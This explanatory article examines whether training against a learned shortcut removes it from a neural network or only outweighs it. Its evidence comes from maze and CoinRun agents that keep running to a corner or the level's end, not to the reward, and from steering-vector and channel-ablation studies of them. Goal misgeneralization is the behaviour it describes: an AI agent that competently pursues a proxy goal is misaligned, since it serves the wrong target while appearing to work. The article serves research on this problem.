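# Does training against a habit remove it from a neural network, or only outweigh it?

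## What is the difference between removing a habit and outweighing it?

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and a training algorithm then adjusts it to make the behaviour that preceded the reward more likely. Most such agents are neural networks, which use many adjustable numbers called weights to turn an input (say, an image) into an output (say, a choice of move). Training produces the agent's rules, rather than a programmer writing them by hand, and sometimes a rule earns reward but isn't the one the designers intended.

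A heuristic, or habit, is a learned tendency to act on a cue that used to lead to reward. For example, an agent whose reward always lies in one corner of its world may simply learn to head for that corner. The usual remedy is decorrelating training, which continues training the agent in situations where the cue and the reward no longer go together. Behaviour usually improves, but training may have removed the habit from the network, or it may have left the habit in place and built up something stronger beside it.

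### The maze task

Much of the work on this question goes back to a small video game in which a mouse has to find a single piece of cheese in a maze. The game is part of Procgen, a set of 16 game-like environments that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Software generates the levels, so an agent cannot do well just by memorising a handful of them. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares.

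The mouse starts at the bottom left. At every step, the network receives a 64×64-pixel colour image of the whole maze and computes a probability for each of five actions (up, down, left, right, stay put). The action is then drawn at random according to those probabilities. The network has no memory, so the probabilities depend only on the current image. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and gives a reward of +10.

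In Procgen's maze game, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese, which is normally placed at random. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) changed the game so that the cheese was always in the top-right corner. They trained an agent on 100,000 of these mazes for 200 million time steps. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still ran to the corner. They call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent remains competent in a situation unlike its training but pursues the wrong goal.

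The training algorithm they used belongs to a family called policy gradient methods, where "policy" means the agent's rule for choosing actions. The core idea, in the account that OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* gives for students, is to raise the probability of actions that lead to higher return (the total reward of an episode) and lower the probability of actions that lead to less. For a single action the update is roughly

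change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(action | image)

Here π(action | image) is the probability the network gave the action it took, and ∇ stands for the direction in which nudging the weights makes that action more likely. A, the advantage, measures how much better the outcome was than expected.

Suppose the mouse turns right at a fork and soon reaches the cheese. The update strengthens whatever inside the network contributed to turning right on that image. That could be something that detects cheese, a general lean towards the top right, or both. The reward is a single number given afterwards, and it contains no information about which of these should have caused the turn.

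The corner is easy to learn because the cheese is always there, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to the same moves in every maze and earn the same 10 points. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a different maze, in which the favoured corner is the top left. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (reach the corner) is also optimal for the true goal (reach the cheese). Training on such levels never discourages going to the corner. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for reaching the corner earns less than it could have, and training on that level discourages that policy.

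The conflict share, p, is the fraction of training situations in which the old cue and the reward favor different actions. In the game with the fixed cheese, p is zero, so reward can't determine which rule the network learns. That depends on which rule is easier for the network and the algorithm to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to have an advantage when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal does, and a fixed direction is plausibly simpler than a small object that has to be found in a cluttered image. The network can also learn both rules, because reward strengthens both tendencies at once.

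### A score with two terms

Some squares in a maze force a choice. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, use the term decision square for the place where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner part. A simple model of the choice gives the cheese path a score relative to the corner path:

score = a·C − b

C is the strength of the cheese signal inside the network, a is the weight that the signal carries in the decision, and b is the pull of the corner. The logistic function turns the score into a probability:

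P(cheese path) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·C − b))

A score of zero means a coin toss. Each additional point multiplies the odds in favour of the cheese by about 2.7.

The score is a rough description of behaviour rather than of the network's internal workings, since the maze networks have 3.5 million weights and none is labelled b. Its form does have some support. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to fetch coloured shapes and then put them in mazes with two objects. They gave every object a single score for each agent and modelled the agent's choice as a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Scores fitted to part of the data correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the held-out pairs. This support is indirect because the agents chose between two objects, not between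 an object and a corner.

Training has removed the habit if the network no longer contains a mechanism by which the old cue pushes its actions, which means b = 0 in the score. Training has outweighed the habit if the old cue still pushes the network's actions but a stronger push usually overrides it, which means b is above zero and a·C is usually larger than b. After removal, the network can still keep track of where the corner is, since a mouse needs some grasp of the maze's layout to get anywhere, but the corner no longer attracts the mouse.

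Here is the probability of taking the cheese path for three imaginary networks, at three strengths of the cheese signal.

| Network | C = 1 | C = 0.5 | C = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 8, b = 3 (outweighed) | 99.3% | 73% | 20% |
| a = 8, b = 0 (removed) | 99.97% | 98% | 83% |
| a = 5, b = 0 (removed) | 99.3% | 92% | 73% |

At full signal, all three networks appear to have lost the habit. Lowering the signal to C = 0.2 might represent cheese that is far away or in a part of the maze where it never appeared during training. At that level, the network with b = 3 goes to the corner four times out of five. The networks with b = 0 are less reliable than before but still find the cheese most of the time.

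A very long test at C = 1 can separate the networks only if the tester already knows a. With a known, the failure counts differ clearly, since 99.3% success means about 67 failures in 10,000 choices and 99.97% means about 3. But a network with a = 5 and b = 0 has a score of exactly 5 at full signal, the same as a network with a = 8 and b = 3, so no number of trials at C = 1 will tell them apart. Training can reach the same success rate by raising a or by lowering b, and the success rate alone doesn't show which happened.

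The difference also matters if the network changes later. Suppose that further training on another task halves a, from 8 to 4. At full signal, a network with b = 0 still takes the cheese path 98% of the time. A network with b = 3 takes it only 73% of the time and goes back to running to the corner the other 27%, although nothing has rewarded that habit in the meantime.

In a third case, only certain contexts activate the old pull, so b is zero in most mazes and large in a few. Mini and colleagues describe the maze network they studied as having "multiple context-dependent goals", which fits this case better than a single fixed b.

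### Looking inside the network

Varying C is informative, but the score, like any behavioural test of this kind, can't distinguish a habit that has been removed from one that is exactly cancelled. A network could still have a corner pull of 3 but also have acquired a constant push of 3 away from the corner. The two would cancel, and the network would behave at every value of C as if b were zero. By the definitions above, this is outweighing (strictly, a tie), because the old mechanism is still active and anything that disturbed the counter-push would expose it. Detecting it requires examining the activations, the numbers that the network computes between the image and the action.

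A channel is one of the parallel grids of numbers that a layer of an image-processing network computes. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels, each 16×16. Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what behaviour depends on it. A steering vector is the difference between two sets of activations, for example from the same maze with and without cheese. Researchers add it to or subtract it from the activations of a later run to change what the agent does.

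### Training from scratch and retraining

Training can remove a habit only if the agent already has it. In retraining, the agent learns the habit before it encounters the varied situations. An agent trained from scratch encounters them from the first step, before any habit has formed.

Strictly, only retraining a network that already has the habit tests whether decorrelating training deletes it. In the maze, this would mean first training a network with the cheese fixed in the corner until it reliably runs there, and confirming that b is well above zero. The next step would be to move the cheese around, continue training the same network until it reliably finds the cheese, and measure b again. If b has gone to zero, the training removed the habit; otherwise, the training outweighed it. A network trained from scratch on the varied mazes gives some idea of how much corner pull to expect without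 that history, but it cannot replace the before-and-after measurement, because b = 0 there might only mean that b never grew.

Retraining tests whether a habit survives training against it only if, in the second stage, following the old cue conflicts with getting the reward. Brown and Young trained maze agents to fetch one object for 3 million steps and then a different object for another 3 million. The agents' preferences for the first object's colour and shape persisted after the second stage, including for features that the new object did not share. But in the runs behind that finding, the second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so the agents never had to choose between the two, and a lingering preference for the old one did not reduce their reward. The result is evidence that learning a new goal does not by itself erase an old one, which is a weaker claim than that a habit survives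 training against it.

The maze networks that researchers have examined most closely have a different limitation, which is that they were all trained from scratch. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of them, and Mini and colleagues explain that the n×n network learned in mazes with the cheese at a random free spot within the top-right n×n squares. The 15×15 network was therefore trained on varied cheese positions from its first step, though always within that region. It did not start out as the 1×1 network and then have its corner habit trained away, so comparing the two means comparing separate agents with separate histories. A lean towards the corner may well have formed and faded early in the 15×15 network's training, but researchers can't tell from the finished network whether it did. They can use these networks to see how strong a corner pull remains when the cheese has varied from the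 start.

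## How did the maze agents behave when the cheese was varied in training?

Spreading the cheese more widely in training made the maze agents better at finding it, but many kept a bias towards the top right. Langosco and colleagues tested networks trained with the cheese in regions ranging from 1×1 to 16×16 squares, using mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. They found that the agent "still uses location as a proxy until the region is quite large". This somewhat surprised them, because running to the exact corner is no longer a reliable way to get the cheese once the region is bigger than one square.

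The pull towards the corner is less surprising because it loses the mouse little reward. When the cheese is somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares of a large maze, a mouse can head up and to the right, start looking once it gets close, and still collect the cheese most of the time. The training algorithm discounts reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so even a 40-step detour reduces the reward by only about 4%. Because the corner was still a useful guide during training, a corner pull in the 5×5 network isn't necessarily a leftover that training failed to remove.

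### How much of the maze does the region cover?

The largest region that Mini and colleagues examined, 15×15, covers many of the mazes completely. The generator makes square mazes with an odd number of squares per side, from 3 to 25, which gives 12 sizes. The seven sizes up to 15×15 fit inside the region, so in those mazes the cheese could be on any free square. If the generator picks all sizes equally often, the cheese was unrestricted in 58% of the 15×15 network's training mazes. In a 25×25 maze, the region covers 225 of 625 squares, or 36%, and the cheese never appeared in the rest.

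The count of seven out of 12 is probably right, but it assumes that the region starts at the corner of the maze. Small mazes sit inside a 25×25 grid with padding around them, so the region could instead start at the corner of the grid. Neither paper gives the rule for small mazes, but Mini and colleagues describe the region as the top-right squares of the maze, which supports the assumption. Starting from the grid's corner would also leave the 1×1 network with no free square for the cheese wherever padding fills that corner.

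### When does the 5×5 network miss the cheese?

Mini and colleagues studied the 5×5 network in most detail. They sampled 10,000 random mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and recorded one run in each. They then excluded mazes without a decision square, where the mouse never has to choose between the cheese and the corner. They also excluded mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, both to test the network outside its training region and because cheese there is probably only a few steps from the decision square. This left 5,239 runs, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. These mazes are harder, so the success rate over all random mazes could well be higher.

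The researchers then tried to predict from the maze's layout whether the agent would reach the cheese. They tested 11 measurements, mostly distances between the cheese, the decision square and the top-right corner, some in a straight line and others in steps along the maze's corridors. Always guessing that the agent reaches the cheese is right 71.4% of the time, and only six of the measurements did better than that on their own. The best was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right 5×5 region, at 77.5%.

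Many of these distances rise and fall together, which makes it hard to assign credit to any one of them. Mini and colleagues therefore refitted the model on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three measurements whose coefficients never changed sign. In the same logistic form as the score in the previous section, their fitted model is

score = 1.355 − 1.405·(cheese to corner) − 0.577·(steps from decision square to cheese) − 0.516·(straight line from decision square to cheese)

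The distances must have been rescaled, since in plain squares they would put the mouse's chance of reaching the cheese close to zero in most mazes. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is common, the mouse reaches the cheese about 79% of the time in an average maze. That falls to about 49% when the cheese is one unit farther from the corner and the other two distances are unchanged.

The model predicts 82.4% of outcomes correctly, making just over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". Most of the gain comes from the distance between the cheese and the corner. Without that measurement, accuracy falls to 75.9%, whereas leaving out either of the other two lowers it by less than one percentage point. So the network's failures follow a pattern, which is why Mini and colleagues describe its goals as context-dependent.

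Straight-line distance to the cheese is a slightly odd thing for a maze solver to depend on, because walls make it a poor guide to the length of the route. Mini and colleagues interpret this dependence as a sign that seeing cheese nearby prompts the network to pursue it. They are more confident that the number of steps to the cheese matters. They show two mazes with the same straight-line distances but a longer route to the cheese in one, and the network is far less likely to go for the cheese when the route is longer.

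Mazes with no cheese give a more direct sign of a pull toward the corner. Removing the cheese sets C to zero in the earlier score, leaving only −b. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes and calculated how likely the unmodified 5×5 network was to walk directly to each square, adjusting for the length of the walk. Squares farther from the route to the top-right corner tended to have lower probabilities, so the mouse favours that route even without cheese.

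### Does the distance effect fade as the region grows?

If varying the cheese gradually removed the pull toward the corner, we might expect distance from the corner to matter less and less as the training region grows. Mini and colleagues fitted the same three-distance model to each network from 3×3 to 15×15. They left out the 1×1 and 2×2 networks because these did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. The table gives the coefficients for the odd-numbered regions and the share of the maze that each region covers (on the reading of the region given above).

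| Training region | Maze sizes fully covered, of 12 | Share of a 25×25 maze | Coefficient on cheese-to-corner distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1 | 1.4% | −1.94 |
| 5×5 | 2 | 4% | −1.28 |
| 7×7 | 3 | 8% | −1.67 |
| 9×9 | 4 | 13% | −1.94 |
| 11×11 | 5 | 19% | −1.21 |
| 13×13 | 6 | 27% | −2.29 |
| 15×15 | 7 | 36% | −1.73 |

The bias towards the corner does not clearly weaken as the cheese region grows. Including the even-numbered regions, the coefficient averages −1.59 for the networks trained with regions from 3×3 to 8×8 and −1.77 for those from 9×9 to 15×15. At first sight, the network with the most varied cheese was about as biased as the one with the least varied.

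The coefficients are too noisy for small differences to mean much. Each regression uses only about 550 mazes, and the 5×5 network's coefficient is −1.28 in this smaller sample but −1.41 in the larger one. There is also only one network per region size, so it is unclear whether the jump from −1.21 at 11×11 to −2.29 at 13×13 is related to the region. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the coefficients and put more weight on their signs, which are negative in all 13 networks.

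A bigger problem is that the coefficient doesn't measure the corner pull. Suppose the cheese signal C weakens steadily as the cheese gets farther from the corner, so that C = C₀ − k·d, where d is the distance and k is the rate of weakening. Putting this into the score a·C − b gives

score = (a·C₀ − b) − a·k·d

The coefficient on distance is −a·k, and b appears only in the constant term. A network with b = 0 and one with b = 3 could therefore have the same coefficient. The constant terms might have helped a little to tell such networks apart, but the published comparison of the 13 networks doesn't include those terms.

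There is good reason to expect the cheese signal to weaken in this way, because a network that only saw cheese in the top right may be bad at noticing it, or at finding a way to it, in the bottom left. This could apply even to the 15×15 network, since the cheese never appeared in 64% of the squares of a 25×25 maze. If the comparison excluded the same mazes as the main analysis, it also contains no 3×3 or 5×5 mazes, because their cheese is always within the top-right 5×5 squares. Large mazes, where the 15×15 network had the least experience, would then make up more of the sample.

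Mini and colleagues note that in certain mazes the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the corner, so missing the cheese does not imply going to the corner. The corner may attract the mouse more strongly when the cheese is far from the corner, in which case the coefficient would partly reflect b. The regression cannot separate this effect from weak cheese-seeking.

The flat coefficients are compatible with the improvement Langosco and colleagues found. Their measure was how well each agent did overall, while the coefficient describes how steeply success falls with distance. An agent can succeed much more often at every distance and still have the same slope.

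### A few random coins

Instead of widening the region where the reward can appear, designers can put it in a completely random place in a few levels and leave the rest unchanged. Langosco and colleagues tried this in CoinRun, another Procgen game, in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, the agent learned to run to the end and generally ignored a coin placed elsewhere.

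The researchers then trained new agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. A share of only 2% greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, and larger shares reduced it further. An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end of the level missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline. It may therefore have already been weakly attracted to coins, and the random levels could strengthen that attraction.

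Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment but varied where the coins were placed instead of how often they were moved. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. They also tested the fixed-coin agent with invisible coins, and it earned nearly the same reward as with visible ones. This suggests that the fixed-coin agent had little or no attraction to the coin, which differs slightly from Langosco and colleagues' account.

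The region had to be quite large in the maze, whereas a narrow strip was enough in CoinRun. One likely reason is that the CoinRun picture scrolls with the character, so a coin just ahead looks much the same anywhere in the level. The maze picture always shows the whole maze, so cheese in the bottom left appears in a part of the image where, for some of the networks, there was never any cheese during training.

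Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of their CoinRun agent had learned different forms of the shortcut. The "actor", which chooses the moves, had learned to move right, while the "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come, had learned to give high estimates near the wall at the end of the level. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor continued through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Training against a shortcut like this would have to change both the actor and the critic.

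### How many random levels are enough?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect of the share of training levels with randomly placed cheese much more finely. Their maze task uses a fixed 13×13 grid and a simplified input that marks walls, mouse and cheese directly, so the network doesn't have to find the cheese in a picture. They varied the share from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and put the cheese in the top-left corner in all other levels. They then tested the trained agents on levels with randomly placed cheese.

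With ordinary training, in which a fixed share of levels had the cheese in a random place, the mouse kept favouring the corner until that share reached about 10%. Under the listed settings, 200 million training steps correspond to roughly 1.56 million levels, so even at a share of 1%, the mouse still ran to the corner after training on more than 15,000 levels with randomly placed cheese. Checks showed that the failing agents could still solve the ordinary levels and reached the corner in the test levels, which rules out general incompetence as the main explanation.

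In theory, training can produce a policy that always runs to the corner, even if doing so is wrong in some levels. If rewards are between 0 and 1, this policy loses on average at most the share of levels in which the corner is wrong. If that share is 1%, the average loss is at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may well stop at this policy, though it need not.

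The threshold also depends on the task. In a second game, the shortcut was to go to a dish that was usually in the same place as the cheese, and ordinary training needed the dish and cheese to be apart in only about 1% of levels. In a third game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests gave reward. The shortcut was to collect too many keys, and the threshold was again around 10%.

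The 5×5 network had the cheese away from the exact corner in the great majority of its training mazes, yet it missed 28.6% of the cheese in the test by Mini and colleagues. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed to move the cheese in only about 10% of training mazes, but they placed it randomly anywhere in the maze. How widely the cheese is spread therefore seems to matter at least as much as how often it is moved, although the two mazes differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison.

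Abdel Sadek and colleagues then compared ordinary training with methods that find the levels an agent handles badly. These methods estimate the agent's regret on each level, meaning the gap between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. They store up to 4,096 high-regret levels and train the agent on those more often. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on random-cheese levels, so these levels accumulate in the store even if they are rare at first.

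In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded with a share of 1%, and some with much less. The strongest combination worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. It altered copies of the stored levels by changing walls and starting positions, and it used an exact calculation of the best possible reward, which is rarely available outside toy problems. Without that calculation, the method estimated the best possible reward on a level as the highest the agent had achieved there. In the keys-and-chests game, this version did worse than ordinary training, probably because an agent that rarely does well on a level provides no evidence that a higher reward is possible.

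Choosing levels with low reward would not work as a substitute for choosing levels with high regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it on the corner task, mazes in which walls completely cut off the cheese made up about 80% of the store for most shares, and the agents learned very little. Regret avoids this problem because it is the gap between the best policy's reward and the agent's, which is zero on an unsolvable maze, where even the best policy gets nothing.

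Some agents with high average scores still failed when the cheese was in particular places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents with the cheese in each of 122 positions, keeping the walls and starting point the same. Larger shares and better methods made the agents reliable in more of these positions, but some agents still had "blind spots" where they did poorly. A blind spot could mean that the corner pull survives in some contexts, or that the agent struggles to reach that square for another reason.

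### None of the networks was retrained

None of these experiments first trained a maze agent with the cheese in a fixed corner and then retrained it with the cheese in varied positions. The n×n networks, the CoinRun agents and the regret-trained agents all started from scratch, each with their own mix of levels.

One of the longer runs comes fairly close to training against a habit that has already formed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued ordinary training in the dish game from 200 million steps to as many as 1,500 million. When 0.1% of the levels opposed the habit of following the dish, the agents still followed it at 200 million steps and then gradually stopped. But the mix of levels was the same throughout, so these rare levels also opposed the habit while it was forming. The lower their share, the less the extra training helped.

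Shah and colleagues describe another similar case, a grid world where an agent earns reward by chopping trees and learns continuously without resets. New trees grow faster when more trees are standing. The agent first learned to chop whatever it found, and in most copies of the world it cleared every tree. Reward stayed near zero for a long time before the agent learned to leave trees alone when only one to three remained. Later it learned to wait until there were about seven. The agent therefore stopped acting on its earlier habit in the situations where it did harm. But Shah and colleagues measured only how strongly the agent went for trees at different stages, which can't distinguish a network that has lost the habit from one that has learned to suppress it.

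## What did researchers find inside the maze network?

Mini and colleagues changed the activations of the 5×5 network while it ran and watched where the mouse went. They soon found parts of the network that respond to the cheese, but parts that respond to the corner were much harder to find.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The researchers concentrated on one layer, about halfway through the network, that has 128 channels and 32,768 activations in total. When they moved the cheese around in a maze, the high values in 11 of the channels moved with it. Channel 55, for example, normally has values of about 0.6 where the cheese is and about −0.2 elsewhere.

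A channel can track the position of the cheese without affecting what the mouse does. To test for an effect, Mini and colleagues used resampling, which replaces some of the network's activations in one maze with its activations from another. Suppose the 11 channels matter only because they carry the position of the cheese. Replacing their activations with those from a second maze should then not change the mouse's behavior if the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should behave as if the cheese were there.

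The results broadly fit this prediction. Across 200 mazes, values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the network's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, while values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, the second figure should have been close to zero, so they apparently carry other information too.

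The researchers also measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. As a control, they did the same with 11 channels picked at random from the rest.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

These percentages are small, perhaps because many squares are in corridors where the mouse has only one sensible way to go. The position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels. But even when the cheese was in the same place, replacing those channels disturbed behaviour more than the control did. Mini and colleagues suspect they had picked channels with large effects on behaviour in general.

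After resampling, if the cheese in the second maze was near the top right, the mouse headed for the matching spot in its own maze. But if that cheese was in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. So the 40% probably includes mazes where the mouse went to the top-right corner instead of its own cheese, as well as mazes where it went to the matching spot.

### Moving the target by hand

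Mini and colleagues then wrote a false cheese signal into the network. They chose a square in the maze and set the matching activation in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times the normal value at the cheese. Although they changed only one number out of 32,768, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze they had chosen.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese from the mazes, targeted each square in turn and calculated how likely the network was to walk there directly. They used the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves. In 13×13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they changed only channel 55 and 0.695 when they made a smaller change to all 11 channels. The difference compounds with every step. On a 20-step route with these probabilities at each step, the network is about four times as likely to walk directly to the target at 0.695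 as at 0.647.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they didn't find. Switching off the 11 known channels would therefore probably not eliminate cheese-seeking.

The edits worked best for squares near the route from the start to the top-right corner. One of the researchers guessed, without calculating it, that they could send the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. So false cheese, like real cheese, attracts the mouse less when it is far from where cheese used to be.

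A faint signal in channel 55 probably isn't the whole explanation, because the false signal was far stronger than a normal one. Later layers may make poor use of a signal from an unfamiliar position, or something may be pulling the mouse back towards the corner.

### What happens when the cheese signal disappears?

The cheese vector is a steering vector that takes the cheese signal out of the whole layer. Mini and colleagues computed it from the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square both times:

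cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations wherever the mouse was in the maze. At the starting square, the subtraction gives the activations for a maze without cheese. Elsewhere the result is less obvious, because the activations also depend on the mouse's position.

In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector cut the median probability of taking the cheese path at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Most of the lost probability went to the path towards the top right, and the probabilities of other actions, such as staying put or turning back, changed little. The probability of taking the cheese path rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005.

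We can put these numbers into the earlier score, a·C − b, if we ignore the other actions and treat the medians as coming from one typical maze. A probability of 0.81 corresponds to a score of about 1.5, and 0.03 to about −3.5. If subtracting the vector sets C to zero, then b is about 3.5 and the cheese signal normally contributes about 4.9. Here b is a rough estimate of how strongly the network prefers the corner path without a cheese signal. It doesn't show what produces that preference, because a network that goes up and to the right by default could give the same numbers.

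The vector seems to work by hiding the cheese at one particular place. Mini and colleagues found that it also worked in other mazes if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, but usually did nothing if the cheese was farther away. In some mazes, the mouse behaved almost exactly as it did when the researchers removed the cheese. In at least one maze it didn't, so hiding the cheese is only an approximate description.

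The researchers also tested whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect. Adding random numbers of similar magnitude made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, but when they subtracted the cheese vector, the mouse could still walk to the top right. The network can therefore steer the mouse there without the cheese signal that the subtraction removes.

Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect on the 5×5 network. If the vector were a general drive towards cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more. The result is easier to explain if the vector signals that cheese is at a particular spot. The network already has that signal when the cheese is there, so strengthening it may not change the mouse's behavior.

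### Adding a pull towards the corner

Turner, who supervised the project, then looked for a vector that would act on the corner and described the result in *Maze-solving agents* (2023). One of his collaborators had noticed that the mouse was more likely to head for the top right when the maze's top-right reachable square was closer to the extreme corner of the picture. Turner took an ordinary maze, made a copy with an extra corridor leading to that extreme corner, and compared the activations, again with the mouse at the start:

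top-right vector = activations with the extra corridor − activations in the original maze

The paper by Mini and colleagues gives these terms in the reverse order and leaves the cheese out of one of the two mazes. Their illustration supports the order given here, and Turner writes that the cheese was the same in both mazes. If only one maze had contained cheese, the vector would partly be a cheese vector.

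Adding the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. In one maze, the unmodified mouse usually settled in a dead end well below the corner, but with the vector it went all the way up. Half the vector had a weaker effect in that maze. Five times the vector did little more than the normal amount, and 20 times the vector wrecked the mouse's behaviour. Small mazes often showed no effect at all.

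The vector also worked in some mazes other than the one it came from, though sometimes imperfectly. In one transfer, the mouse went up and then right but didn't quite reach the corner. A vector from a very small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger one, possibly because the padding around a small maze puts its top-right corner near the centre of the picture. If so, the vector carries information about a place in the picture rather than a general tendency to head for the maze's top-right corner.

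Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. Turner commented, "I wish I knew why." One reader suggested that the vector changes what the network registers about the maze, so it acts as if a path led all the way to the corner. This would explain why subtraction does nothing, since an ordinary maze has no such path and so there is no signal to remove. It would also mean the vector uses whatever attracts the mouse to the corner but does not contain it.

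Subtracting the vector was a more important test than adding it for the question of whether training removes a habit. If subtraction had stopped the mouse from going to the corner and left its other abilities intact, researchers could have switched the habit off and compared its strength between networks. Adding the vector shows only that the network responds to a stronger corner signal.

Mini and colleagues also tried both changes at once, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme top right. The effects roughly added up, although the researchers had expected the two changes to interfere with each other.

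### Do the other maze networks respond in the same way?

Turner also tried the cheese vector on Langosco and colleagues' other maze networks. Before looking, he estimated an 80% chance that it would visibly work in at least seven of the 14. It worked in nearly all of them, including the one trained with cheese in the top-right 15×15 squares.

The 1×1 network never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to test. The 2×2 network seldom does, so its result was ambiguous. The effect was less clean in the 14×14 network, where subtracting the full vector may have been too much. Adding the vector to the 6×6 network increased cheese-seeking in the maze that Turner tried, though it had not done so in the 5×5 network.

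Turner judged these results by looking at maps of the mouse's preferred moves, and he reports them for the cheese vector only. The results show that the method doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one network. They don't compare how strongly each network heads for the corner once the cheese is hidden, which is the comparison that matters most here. If the 15×15 network had wandered without any preference while the 5×5 network went straight to the corner, that would suggest more varied training had left a weaker pull toward the corner.

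### Channels that point up or right

Betley's *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines the same 5×5 network much closer to its output, at the last convolutional layer. This layer consists of image-like grids, which the layers after it turn into action probabilities. Betley compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. One of the grids, channel 121, changed a great deal between the two mazes.

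The values in channel 121 added up to 36.7 and 35.3 in the two versions of the maze where the way to the cheese was up. In six versions where the mouse had to go another way, the total was between 1.4 and 10.4. High values therefore looked like a signal to go up.

Betley then placed the mouse on the decision square of 25×25 mazes and kept only cases where the channel's total was above 30. There were 1,000 mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares and 1,000 with cheese elsewhere.

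| Position of the cheese | Mouse goes up | Up leads to the cheese | Up leads to the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-right 5×5 squares | 99.7% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Elsewhere | 95.1% | 39.1% | 60.9% |

The mouse nearly always goes up when channel 121 is high, wherever the cheese is. Inside the training region, going up leads to the cheese, but elsewhere it more often leads towards the corner. Channel 73 does the same for moves to the right. When its total was above 30 and the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse went right in 98% of cases, even though going right led to the corner 67% of the time.

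We can't tell whether the 61% is a sign that channel 121 tracks the corner. When the cheese is far from the top right, the branch that goes up will often lead to the corner anyway, so a channel that ignored both the cheese and the corner might also point to the corner most of the time in these mazes. Betley doesn't give the figure for all decision squares where the mouse can go up, which we would need to judge whether 61% is high. Betley warns that the decision squares in the two groups differ in their distance from the cheese and the corner, which probably exaggerates the contrast between the groups.

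In a further experiment, Betley tested whether channel 121 causes the moves by setting the whole channel to zero in 1,000 mazes. The cheese was in the bottom-right corner, so going up was usually a mistake. The mazes were 15×15 because the mouse rarely finds cheese in the bottom right of a 25×25 maze.

| | Original network found the cheese | Original network missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Network without channel 121 found the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
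| Network without channel 121 missed it | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The original network found the cheese in 40.1% of the mazes, and the network without channel 121 found it in 52.3%. The four cells add up to only 98%, which leaves 20 mazes unaccounted for. The gain of about 12 percentage points would shrink to 10 if only the original network succeeded in those 20 mazes, and grow to about 14 if only the changed network did. The missing mazes therefore don't affect the conclusion that channel 121 hurt the network's performance in this setting.

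The experiment is good evidence that high values in channel 121 make the mouse go up. It is weaker evidence about the corner, since almost any change that made the mouse go up less would help when the cheese is at the bottom. The channel also helps the mouse reach cheese that is up, so zeroing it everywhere would probably make the network less successful in the training region. Without the channel, the mouse still missed the cheese in nearly half of the mazes.

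Betley also zeroed the 16 channels that seemed most important in the original pair of mazes. This changed the mouse's behaviour a lot, but it would still have gone to the cheese rather than the corner. The test was crude because some of those channels never come close to zero in normal operation. Betley hypothesises that many components each contribute towards a particular move and that the final layers add up these contributions. Betley also guesses that the network first learned to go to the corner and never fully lost this habit, although examining the finished network can't confirm this.

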